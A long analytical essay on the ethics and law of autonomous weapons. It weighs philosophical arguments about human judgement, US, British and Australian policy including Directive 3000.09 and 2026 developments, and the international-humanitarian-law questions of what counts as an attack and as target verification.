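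They illustrate the last step with civilian examples. An accountant whose client lets him see her financial records may not send them to another firm. An executive may not hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. In the same way, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills, as he would if he sent trained dogs or children to kill them. A volunteer wounded by the machine has reason to resent the officer who sent it, though he would have no good reason to resent an enemy rifleman who shot him.

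A gun is different because the soldier who fires it chooses the target, whatever the distance. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people the missile kills, but he still makes the targeting decision and can grapple with how serious it is, knowing that an enemy could do the same to his own side.

Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that their argument fails whether the weapon is simple or sophisticated. If it is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the commander does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their right to it after all. Skerker and colleagues deny that a machine must be a moral agent to follow the rules. It might follow them better than soldiers do because it detects more and reacts faster, without understanding morality at all.

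Skerker and colleagues grant the first half, however, which is a large concession. If the commander's weapon only matches the shape and heat of a tank, it is plausibly a tool, and the argument does not apply to it. The argument covers only machines sophisticated enough to do the targeting themselves but which are not moral agents, and Skerker and colleagues do not say exactly where that range begins.

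The comparison with the accountant also has a gap, because a client can agree in advance that the firm may send her records elsewhere. If we are to imagine the terms that soldiers would accept, we could also imagine them accepting machines. The second step appeals to terms that benefit both sides, and a soldier might well prefer an enemy weapon that never shot the wounded to a frightened conscript who sometimes did. Skerker and colleagues would answer that nobody can give permission to a thing that cannot have duties. But the soldier could give permission to the enemy commander and let the commander choose the means.

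They mainly want to explain why many people find killing by machine grotesque, and they think their explanation can hold even if the moral equality of combatants is false. They leave conscripts aside and do not claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are wrong in every case.

### The last chance to spare someone

Philosophers disagree about whether the killer's understanding matters in this way. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes a tradition going back to Aquinas, in which the killer's intentions matter, from one in which all that matters is whether the target has become liable to attack. In the second tradition, a tank crew that is liable to attack is liable whether a pilot or a machine attacks it.

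Leveringhaus also doubts that autonomous weapons violate soldiers' dignity in any new way. When a soldier fires a mortar at an enemy position, the shell may kill any of the soldiers there, or none. If one dies, the only explanation may be that he was a combatant in the wrong place. A machine that attacks one enemy soldier and not the next is no more arbitrary than the mortar fire.

Leveringhaus still thinks something is lost, and he explains what in his Argument from Human Agency. A person can refuse an order to kill, but an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target. If no person remains at the point of attack, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Lussu changed his mind with his rifle aimed at the Austrian officer, which he could do only because the decision was still his.

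Leveringhaus accepts the objection that enemy soldiers have no right to such mercy, but replies that morality involves more than rights. Killing someone can be permissible and still undesirable, and pity can be a good motive for holding back.

A harder objection is that modern weapons have already removed most of the opportunity for a human to judge each killing. During NATO's war in Kosovo, pilots flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs at given coordinates without seeing the people below. Leveringhaus answers that each pilot still had to decide whether to press the button. He concedes that a supervisor's chance to stop a fast automated weapon may be extremely small, and concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than people suppose.

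Leveringhaus notes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders. The evidence for how often is poor, as the doubts about Marshall's figures show, but the argument requires only that a soldier can hold back and that this ability is worth something. Since enemy soldiers have no right to mercy, though, other benefits can outweigh the loss of this ability. Leveringhaus accepts that autonomous weapons might be justified if they saved enough lives, but leaves it to their defenders to prove that they would.

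The loss of the power to relent also varies with how a force uses the weapon. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands soon after the crew fires it. The tank-hunting weapon may strike two hours after the commander's last decision, by which time the tank crews may have stopped fighting. A commander who could watch the weapon and recall it would keep some of that power.

### Killing by category

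In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) examine what happens to restraint when armed forces turn killing into a system. Supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, say that machines would not act out of anger or frustration. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. Officials sorted people into categories, and many participants did routine jobs inside a large organisation. Sorting people this way hides the differences between them, including those that might show that a particular person is not a proper target.

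The system also changes the people who run it. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral restraint. When an authority approves violence, people become more willing to condone it. Routine breaks the violence into small tasks, leaving fewer moments when anyone would question it. Dehumanisation strips victims of their human status, and Kelman thought it also affected killers, who lost their sense of acting on their own values.

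Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three, because operators will defer to a machine that seems neutral and superior, each person will handle one part of the process, and software will reduce the target to a pattern in data.

Proponents of this view cite the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by "body count". This put pressure on troops to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and they often identified suspects by little more than a conical hat or loose-fitting clothes. Wayne Smith, a US medic, recalled "a real incentivizing of death". Proponents also cite the later American drone programme. Officials at first defended its strikes by saying they targeted confirmed terrorists of the highest level, but the standard for choosing targets fell as strikes became routine. President Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy"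 and that he had to impose reforms. An intelligence source said the people analysts tracked had become mere "selectors", whom nobody called by name.

Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller reply that people still make the decision when they use an autonomous weapon, because the machine only carries out their intentions. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. They argue that it is hard to verify what an AI system will do because engineers have to train it and keep updating it, and they doubt that any such system will work consistently in the confusion of war. They concede that people also fail constantly, and cite research attributing close to half the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. But they object that machines lack the human capacity to recognise, at least sometimes, when to hold back.

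Renic and Schwarz do not equate autonomous weapons with the atrocities they discuss, including the Nazi camps, and they say that systematic killing long predates the technology. Their history supports the claim that killing by category erodes restraint. It gives less support to the demand that a person judge each killing, because people chose the targets in Vietnam and in the drone programme, and restraint still eroded. Quotas and loose categories, such as "anyone in a conical hat", seem to have caused much of that erosion, and a commander can impose those on soldiers as easily as on machines. A machine's target profile can also be far narrower, for example if it is limited to tanks.

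### Bombs and mines

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that bombs and mines cannot act for reasons or respect anyone either. A bomb cannot decide to spare someone after it is dropped, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If armies may use these weapons, it seems odd to forbid one that at least checks whether its target is a tank.

A bomb aimed at a fuel depot meets the demand for human judgement because a person selected the depot. Mines are a harder case because nobody selects the people they kill. The comparison with mines defeats Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons leave no relation between persons. Sparrow largely accepts this, which leaves only his appeal to convention. Asaro's argument survives for anyone willing to condemn mines as well, which is not an absurd position. Sparrow points out that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines without making them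 more comfortable with robots.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that only a weapon that chooses its victims needs good reasons for choosing them, and an ordinary mine makes no choice. This saves the argument, but it implies that a smart mine able to recognise and spare civilians would face a serious objection that an ordinary mine does not. They accept this strange result, and would weigh the objection against the lives the smart mine saved. Skerker and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because their objection applies to a more discriminating weapon but not to a crude one that is merely a tool.

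The arguments from mercy and from restraint hold up best in the comparison, because neither needs a sharp line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Leveringhaus can say that any weapon is worse the more it removes the chance to relent. Renic and Schwarz, who are concerned with how armed forces come to behave, can object to a bombing campaign run by quota on the same grounds. But then neither argument shows that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. A short deployment against a known column might undermine mercy and restraint less than a long bombing campaign in which a person approved every target.

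### What public aversion can prove

Several of these writers start from a common feeling that there is something horrible about a machine killing a person, and Sparrow's appeal to convention depends on it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured public attitudes by surveying 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos questioned adult internet users online between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

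Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses involved no lethal force. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested ways to attack during combat, or controlled a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units "without human intervention". That last system received the lowest average rating in all nine countries. Respondents also said how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The averages from three of the countries show the pattern:

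| | UK | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

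Only one of the nine averages, the British one for the autonomous system, fell below 4, the middle of the scale. People in these three countries endorsed the general principle very strongly but were divided over a system that appears to break it. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the question described a defence system and "enemy units" may have made people think of vehicles more than of soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have counted for more if the question had described an offensive weapon. About a quarter of the British and German respondents and a third of the French did not rate the autonomous system.

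People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but ratings were more strongly related to the belief that AI benefits society (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and 0.74, respectively). Across all six uses, principled opposition had almost no relation to support. These are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot show what caused people's opinions. The survey also left out countries at the centre of current wars, such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

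Leveringhaus warns against relying on a "Yuck factor", because people can feel disgust at harmless things and none at harmful ones. The feeling varies even among philosophers, and one of the three who made the argument about ceded rights admits to being no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist. Even if everyone shared the aversion, it would not show that machines cannot have duties, or that soldiers have ceded their rights only to other people.

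Sparrow's argument is different, because he thinks shared attitudes help to determine what counts as disrespect. The survey gives that claim only limited support. Respondents strongly agreed with the general principle, as Sparrow would expect, but they disagreed widely about the autonomous system, and a convention like the one against mutilating corpses needs wide agreement about the act itself. Attitudes may also change as people grow used to AI. If the aversion faded, Sparrow would have to say that launching the same weapon at the same soldiers had become less disrespectful.

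## The view that authorising deployment is itself the human judgement

Before releasing the two-hour weapon, a commander must decide whether the column is worth attacking and whether a pilot or an ordinary missile would do the job with less danger to other people. The commander must also find out who else uses the road, whether friendly tanks could stray onto it, and how often the weapon mistook a tractor for a tank in testing, and then set the area and time limit accordingly. Defenders of deployment authorisation hold that a commander who does all this and launches the weapon has judged the use of force, and that the weapon only carries out that judgement.

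On this view, human judgement applies to the attack as a whole. When a pilot hits the third tank in a column before the fourth, the choice is usually tactical, because both crews are lawful targets and neither has a stronger claim to mercy. If the commander has good reason to think that everything on the road that fits the target profile is a lawful target, choosing among the tanks adds little of moral importance. A single decision of the kind Asaro demands can then cover all the crews.

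The commander may also be better placed to judge than the pilot. A headquarters has maps, legal advisers and perhaps an hour to think, while a pilot under fire may have a few seconds and a poor view.

This argument works only if the commander understands the weapon when releasing it. A commander who knows only that it destroys tanks has approved its use without judging it. The commander also has to predict what will be on the road for the next two hours, whereas the pilot can look. A reason to hold fire that arises after launch, such as a crew climbing out with their hands raised, will make no difference unless somebody foresaw it and built the weapon to respond. The argument is therefore strong when the weapon searches one road for five minutes, and gets weaker as the area and the time increase.

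### Whose choice it is

Michael Robillard, a philosopher and former US Army officer, thinks critics of autonomous weapons have an incoherent picture of them. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) he replied to Sparrow and to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who in his view treat the machine as making real decisions for which it cannot be responsible. Robillard argues that either the machine really decides, in which case it is an agent and can be responsible for what it does, or its so-called decisions are those of the people who designed and deployed it. In the second case, he regards the weapon as something like a social institution, a set of procedures that people have agreed on and built into hardware.

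Susanne Burri, writing at about the same time, also places the choice with designers and commanders. She examines and rejects four arguments that a targeting decision made by a machine is always morally flawed.

Existing drones give this position some support. The American company Anduril sells the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to strike. An armed force could presumably remove that step without altering the airframe or the sensors. A human would make that choice and could hardly blame the drone for the result.

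Robillard's argument shows that no machine has taken the decision away from people, but it does not follow that a person decided to attack the particular tank that the weapon hits. The designers choose the training images and the tests, and the commander chooses the road and the hours, but it may be that none of them thought about that tank and that nobody decided to select it. Robillard can reply that the same is true of many consequences of rules, and that we still attribute them to the people who knowingly adopted the rules. This seems right as an account of who is answerable in general. It will not satisfy a critic who thinks the target is owed a decision about him in particular, because a rule about tanks is not such a decision.

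### Deciding early and not reconsidering

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends the gap in time between the decision and the strike. In *Fire and Forget* (2021), he argued against the view that killing should always happen under direct human control, and described situations where it would be right to activate a weapon and leave it to act. One is when someone expects to be dead, or unable to supervise, by the time the weapon is needed. More generally, MacIntosh thinks it can be rational to commit in advance and not reconsider.

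Suppose a commander decides in the morning, with good intelligence and legal advice, that tanks must not cross a certain bridge. By the afternoon the commander may be exhausted, out of contact or frightened into striking at anything that moves, so there is a case for letting the morning's decision stand. Letting it stand may also deter the enemy from approaching the bridge, if they know that nobody will relent.

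MacIntosh and Leveringhaus disagree about the value of reconsidering. Leveringhaus values the moment at which a soldier such as Lussu can change his mind, but MacIntosh's argument is a reminder that people also change their minds for the worse. A commander may reconsider because of a change of mood, and a sensible person might well want protection against that. But a commander may also reconsider because the facts have changed, and plans normally lapse when something happens that they did not allow for. A weapon that nobody can recall prevents the commander from acting on either kind of second thought. To guard against changes of mood while still responding to changes in the facts, the designers would have to know beforehand which changes matter and make the weapon able to detect them. They can do this for an expired time limit, but much less easily for a surrender.

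### Fallible soldiers and accurate weapons

Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical exhaustion distort decisions, especially in combat. A fair test would compare the weapon with the soldiers an army actually has.

This argument extends easily to a stronger claim, that commanders ought to use autonomous weapons where they are more accurate. If a commander has two ways of stopping the column and one will probably kill fewer civilians, it seems wrong to choose the other to preserve a human decision. The United States made a related case to the UN group of experts in March 2018, in a paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. Among other things, it proposed that munitions could disarm themselves, that software could alert commanders to nearby civilians, and that automated targeting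 could strike military objects more accurately.

The stronger claim is hard to resist when its condition holds, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough fall in mistakes could outweigh their objection. But a weapon's accuracy depends on the task and the place. One that beats pilots at finding tanks on an open road may be useless at telling a fighter from a farmer. Nor is accuracy by itself a reason to leave people out. If a machine's sensors are better than a pilot's eyes, the pilot could check what the machine has found and then approve or refuse the strike. The argument for full autonomy needs the further premise that waiting for approval would make the result worse. That is plausible when dozens of missiles arrive at once or when jamming cuts the link to the operator, but less so for a slow drone with a good radio link over an empty road.

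The claim also concerns what a commander should do, all things considered. A very accurate weapon might be the right one to use even if launching it involved no judgement about its victims. Supporters of deployment authorisation want to show instead that the launch is itself a judgement, and they can appeal to a practice much older than the current debate.

### Hold, tight and free

Commanders in air defence have long authorised fire against classes of target. An aircraft may be in range for only a minute or two, and a commander responsible for a whole region cannot approve each shot. The commander therefore sets a weapons control status, which tells every missile crew how sure it must be before it fires. American and allied forces use three:

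| Status | When a crew may fire | An aircraft nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew leaves it alone |
| Weapons tight | At targets identified as hostile | The crew leaves it alone |
| Weapons free | At anything not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

Under "tight", crews apply the commander's criteria for judging an aircraft hostile, which may include its speed, height, course and failure to answer an electronic challenge. The commander can set different statuses for different blocks of airspace or kinds of target, for example "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aeroplanes. Crews may defend themselves under all three statuses.

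A commander who orders "weapons free" over a stretch of coast makes a judgement about force without selecting any aircraft. The order depends on an estimate of how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby, how bad an attack would be, and which mistake would be worse. If the crews shoot down an airliner that the commander should have expected, the order itself was a bad one. The analogy with autonomous weapons holds in these respects. A person can judge the use of force against a class of targets and remain answerable for that judgement, and armed forces relax or tighten the requirement as the danger changes.

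The "tight" and "free" statuses cover the same kinds of target but differ in what a crew should do when it is unsure. A target profile can leave that open. A profile built on the shape and heat of a tank identifies the type of object but not whose it is. The commander on the road would have to know how the weapon treats a doubtful case, such as a tank half hidden by a barn or a captured vehicle that friendly troops are driving home. Deciding how certain an identification must be before the weapon fires is as much a judgement about force as drawing the boundary on the map.

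The analogy fails because a control status gives a person permission to fire, and that person can still decide not to. A crew under "weapons free" may hold fire because an unidentified aircraft is descending towards a civilian runway with its wheels down. The crew members can also query or refuse the order, and investigators can question them afterwards. In American practice, a unit that loses contact with headquarters switches to what air defenders call autonomous operation, in which its own commander takes full responsibility for engagements. "Autonomous" here describes a person who must judge alone. When a commander releases an autonomous weapon, no one makes a second judgement before a target that fits the profile triggers a strike.

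The settings are different too. Air defenders mostly shoot at machines coming towards them in a sky with few other objects, and the commander can change the status by radio within moments. The tank-hunting weapon searches for people on the ground and may be out of contact. The comparison is closest for a missile battery running in automatic mode under "weapons free", with a crew watching. But that battery is a supervised autonomous weapon, so citing it amounts to pointing out that armies already use such weapons, which is a question of precedent.

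### Judgment instead of control

American policy comes close to the view that authorising deployment is enough. In November 2012 the United States published Directive 3000.09, the first detailed policy on autonomous weapons from any country, and the Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

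Both versions require designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists this design requirement alongside a separate one for people: whoever authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement under the policy means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

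More than seventy states would prefer a binding rule that mentions human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American diplomats have resisted the word "control" for years. At the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, they rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that the law of war already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and that a fixed standard of control would hamper forces whose enemies do not follow one. They add that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life.

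The United States gave a more philosophical reason in a white paper on human-machine interaction, submitted to the same group of experts in August 2018. It argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, pressing the button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Automation, meanwhile, can help carry out a commander's intention, as when a guided bomb lands where the crew aimed it. The United States therefore treated the commander's intention as the thing to protect and manual control as one way of protecting it.

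The example of the reflexive operator shows that control is not sufficient, but not whether judgement requires it. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgement and the physical act that stops a weapon from doing harm. When the 2023 directive dropped several uses of the word, a Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement and that removing it was "cleaner". The organisation's complaint has some merit, because a commander may think carefully about attacking a stretch of road, but if the weapon then moves into the next village, the attack that takes place is not the one the commander considered.

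The directive provides for this kind of control. It requires designers to ensure that an autonomous weapon finishes its engagements within the time the commander intends and, since 2023, within the intended geographic area. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or prompt the operator for further input. These requirements provide much of the control that the deployment view depends on, though the directive uses a different term for it.

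Another change in the directive's wording matters more for this view than its critics have noticed. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements". In 2012 these included any use of force that damaged people or things the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 text covers only force directed against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Human Rights Watch worries that the definition now excludes harm to bystanders, while the Pentagon official said the purpose was to broaden it. On either reading, the definition depends on what the commander intended, which is hard to determine when the commander has authorised a class of targets. The commander's plan did not include the second armoured unit on the road, but its tanks fit the instructions. If intending to strike tanks there counts as intending to strike any tank there, very few engagements will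 count as unintended.

### Senior review and its waiver

A commander in the field cannot test a weapon's software, so has to rely on people who have tested it. Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon can keep to limits of time and place, and that testing has been realistic. The 2023 version requires a new review if the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the intended targets change substantially. Some weapons are exempt, notably supervised defences that strike objects such as incoming missiles to protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attack.

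These reviews are part of what makes a decision to deploy a knowing one, but it is unclear whether they happen. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or someone had waived the requirement. Asked again in 2023, an official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that he could not comment on individual weapons.

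The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the process, though not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need". This is a problem for anyone who relies on the commander's judgement at launch, because in an emergency the commander is under the most pressure to use a new weapon and, after a waiver, would know least about how it behaves.

### The British and Australian formulas

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, sets out the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" and applies it to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The paper allows this involvement to be either live supervision or setting the limits within which a weapon operates. Britain thus accepts more openly than the United States that setting limits can be enough. "Involvement" is also the weakest of the terms in use, since a technician who loads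 the weapon is involved in the attack without judging it.

In a 2019 paper for the UN experts, Australia described a "system of control" that builds up in stages, from law and policy through design, testing, training and rules of engagement to the use of the weapon and the evaluation afterwards. No single stage has to provide all the control. This resembles Ekelhof's account of NATO targeting, in which many people shape a strike before anyone fires, and it describes realistically how armed forces restrain their members. It also has a weakness that the American formula lacks, because each person in the chain may assume that another has weighed the attack, and one cannot tell from a long list of controls who, if anyone, has done so.

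All three governments permit deployment authorisation in some circumstances. They differ mainly in where they look for the human contribution. The United States looks to the minds of commanders and operators, the United Kingdom to some role that people play, and Australia to the whole process.

### The directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states the aim as the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September, but it is not publicly clear whether the Department met it, and most discussion is still based on the 2023 text.

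The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, but it also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude an AI weapon out of radio contact for two hours, and would rest on the same idea of control that American diplomats reject in Geneva. The words "as needed" probably let the Department avoid this reading.

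Officials have not always described the current policy accurately. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The directive also permits autonomous weapons, so the statement is true only if "in the loop" includes the person who launches the weapon. In that case, the official has assumed the deployment view without arguing for it.

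A dispute with a supplier had already brought the directive to public attention. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. The Lieber Institute notes that the OpenAI contract referred to the government's existing requirements for human control. Under the June memorandum, agencies must, with limited exceptions, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against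 its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend.

The Department's position in this dispute follows naturally from the deployment view. If the commander's judgement at launch makes a use of force legitimate, a supplier who rules out certain uses in advance is substituting its judgement for the commander's. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command and not with an outside regulator. Still, the commander can judge only with knowledge of what the model does, and the company that built it has much of that knowledge. A supplier's refusal might reflect a moral objection, which competes with the commander's judgement, or a technical warning, which does not compete with it and which the commander should want to hear.

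The revision must also deal with harder cases than the one the directive's drafters had in mind. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. The attack began under specific authorisation but now relies on deployment authorisation, though nobody has made a new decision. The deployment view can allow for this if the commander expected the tanks to scatter and approved the search. If the commander approved only a strike on the formation, the decision to launch did not include a judgement about searching for and attacking the scattered tanks.

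In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that people look for autonomy in the drone when it increasingly lies in the programs that combine sensor data, assign targets and direct many drones at once. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any such program that can select and engage targets by itself, which would bring it under the directive's requirements. Although they do not discuss it, these programs create a problem of scale for the deployment view. A commander can think through a deployment that lasts two hours on one road. Someone who switches on a program that directs strikes across a whole front for months has also authorised a deployment, but nobody could form a view in advance of the attacks that will follow.

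### How much judgement is appropriate

The most common criticism of the American formula is that "appropriate" sets no minimum standard. Human Rights Watch points out that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal to the two congressional committees that oversee the armed forces, adds that the Department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. On the most permissive reading, a commander could meet the requirement by glancing at a map and pressing a key, provided somebody deemed that level of judgement appropriate.

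American officials reply that they left the term flexible on purpose. In a white paper of August 2018, they argue that the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones over a base may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. The weapons control statuses support this reply, since nobody thinks air defenders should use the same one of the three in every war.

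The reply correctly answers a demand for uniformity, but the critics could ask only for a minimum, which is compatible with a requirement that varies from case to case. Air-defence crews work under three statuses, and none of them allows a crew to fire at an aircraft it has identified as friendly. The case for deployment authorisation itself suggests a minimum. Whoever launches the weapon should know how it behaves in similar surroundings, should have considered what else it might meet there, and should have set limits short enough for that assessment to stay true. The amount of judgement required could still differ between a ship at sea and a street. A defender of the American position might object that even this minimum would invite arguments in court about how much knowledge was enough, but commanders already face such arguments over proportionality, which the law also leaves unquantified.

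Congress has begun to add some detail to the requirement for human judgement. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thinks the Senate text elaborates the principle, whereas NOTUS reported that it fails to explain what human judgement would look like. Both are right, because the bill adds detail about the machine's features, but a commander could have all of them available and still launch the weapon without thinking.

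In July the Democratic congressman Don Beyer used plainer language to promote a bipartisan bill on human oversight, saying that no machine should have the power to decide "on its own" to kill someone (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Robillard could agree with that without ruling out any weapon, since on his account the machine never decides anything. A rule meant to restrict the two-hour weapon would have to specify what the commander must know before the launch, and how far from the launch, in time and distance, that knowledge can still count as a judgement about the attack.

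## The view that human judgement must cover each attack within set limits

A third position lies between requiring a person to judge each killing and treating the decision to launch as sufficient judgement. Its supporters insist that a person be able to judge each attack in the circumstances in which it will take place, but not that a person choose every target. On this view, a commander may release the two-hour weapon against the armoured column only if the limits on the road, the hours and the kind of target are narrow enough to foresee what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. A commander who sends the same weapon across a whole valley for an afternoon cannot foresee this, even with careful thought beforehand.

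The position rests mainly on law, because the law of war already demands judgement attack by attack.

### How much one attack can include

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, minimising harm to civilians and refraining from disproportionate attacks. Customary law also imposes the duty to verify on states outside the treaty. Britain's military manual applies the Article 57 duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided the person has some discretion over the attack.

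The treaty defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary", but does not specify whether six strikes in two hours count as one attack or six.

The answer determines how much a single authorisation can cover. If the whole deployment is one attack, the commander can carry out these duties once, before the launch. If each strike is an attack, there were six, and the commander judged none of them separately. The answer also affects the proportionality assessment. A strike on a tank beside a full bus might be excessive if judged alone, yet seem acceptable if the commander weighs the deaths on the bus against the destruction of an entire column.

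Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Jonathan Kwik traces much of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to this disagreement, and notes that the narrowest definition, under which every firing is an attack, would practically rule the weapons out. Lawyers also disagree about whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, when the sensors pick out a possible target, or when the system commits to striking it.

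The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats each strike on a particular person or object as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated. Whoever launches the weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Nobody could do this for a large area or a long period, so the ICRC also wants strict limits on both.

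The opposite danger is that commanders will define "attack" so broadly that it covers a month of operations along a front. Richard Moyes warned against this in a 2019 paper on target profiles for the British campaign group Article 36. He argues that an attack must have boundaries in space, time and concept, that people must make a fresh legal decision before a weapon moves from one attack to the next, and that commanders should not merge several distinct objectives into one. Additional Protocol I already has a similar rule, which forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target.

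A workable unit for human judgement is probably larger than a single shot and smaller than a campaign, and consists of the strikes that one assessment of the facts can cover. Strikes on a known column on a known road form such a unit. When a second armoured force drives into the area after ninety minutes, the facts have changed, and attacking its tanks requires another decision.

### What verification requires

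Even a narrow deployment raises a timing problem. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a commander cannot finish verifying the target at launch if the weapon will select it.

He divides verification into four tasks. The first three are gathering information about a possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, and deciding whether the target is legally a military objective. The fourth, which he calls individuation, is confirming that the object about to be struck is that same target. In NATO's planned strike on the fuel depot, analysts and lawyers do most of this work at headquarters, and the aircrew complete it by identifying the depot just before they release the bomb.

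The duty concerns a particular person or object. Someone who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets may still not know whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support for this reading in case law and military manuals. When the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević appealed against his conviction, the judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and looked at who was targeted in each incident. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target until the strike, even after it has been put on an approved list.

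A commander using an autonomous weapon can decide before launch that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but has no particular tank to verify yet. The weapon has to identify one after launch, and how much that involves depends on its design. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area searching for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The emissions it detects also define its target category, so identifying a target requires little further analysis.

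Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. In his hypothetical use, the weapon searches for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks the candidates and tracks one until impact. It uses visual features learned from examples as a proxy for the legal category, and these may match the category poorly. Much more of the verification therefore depends on the machine.

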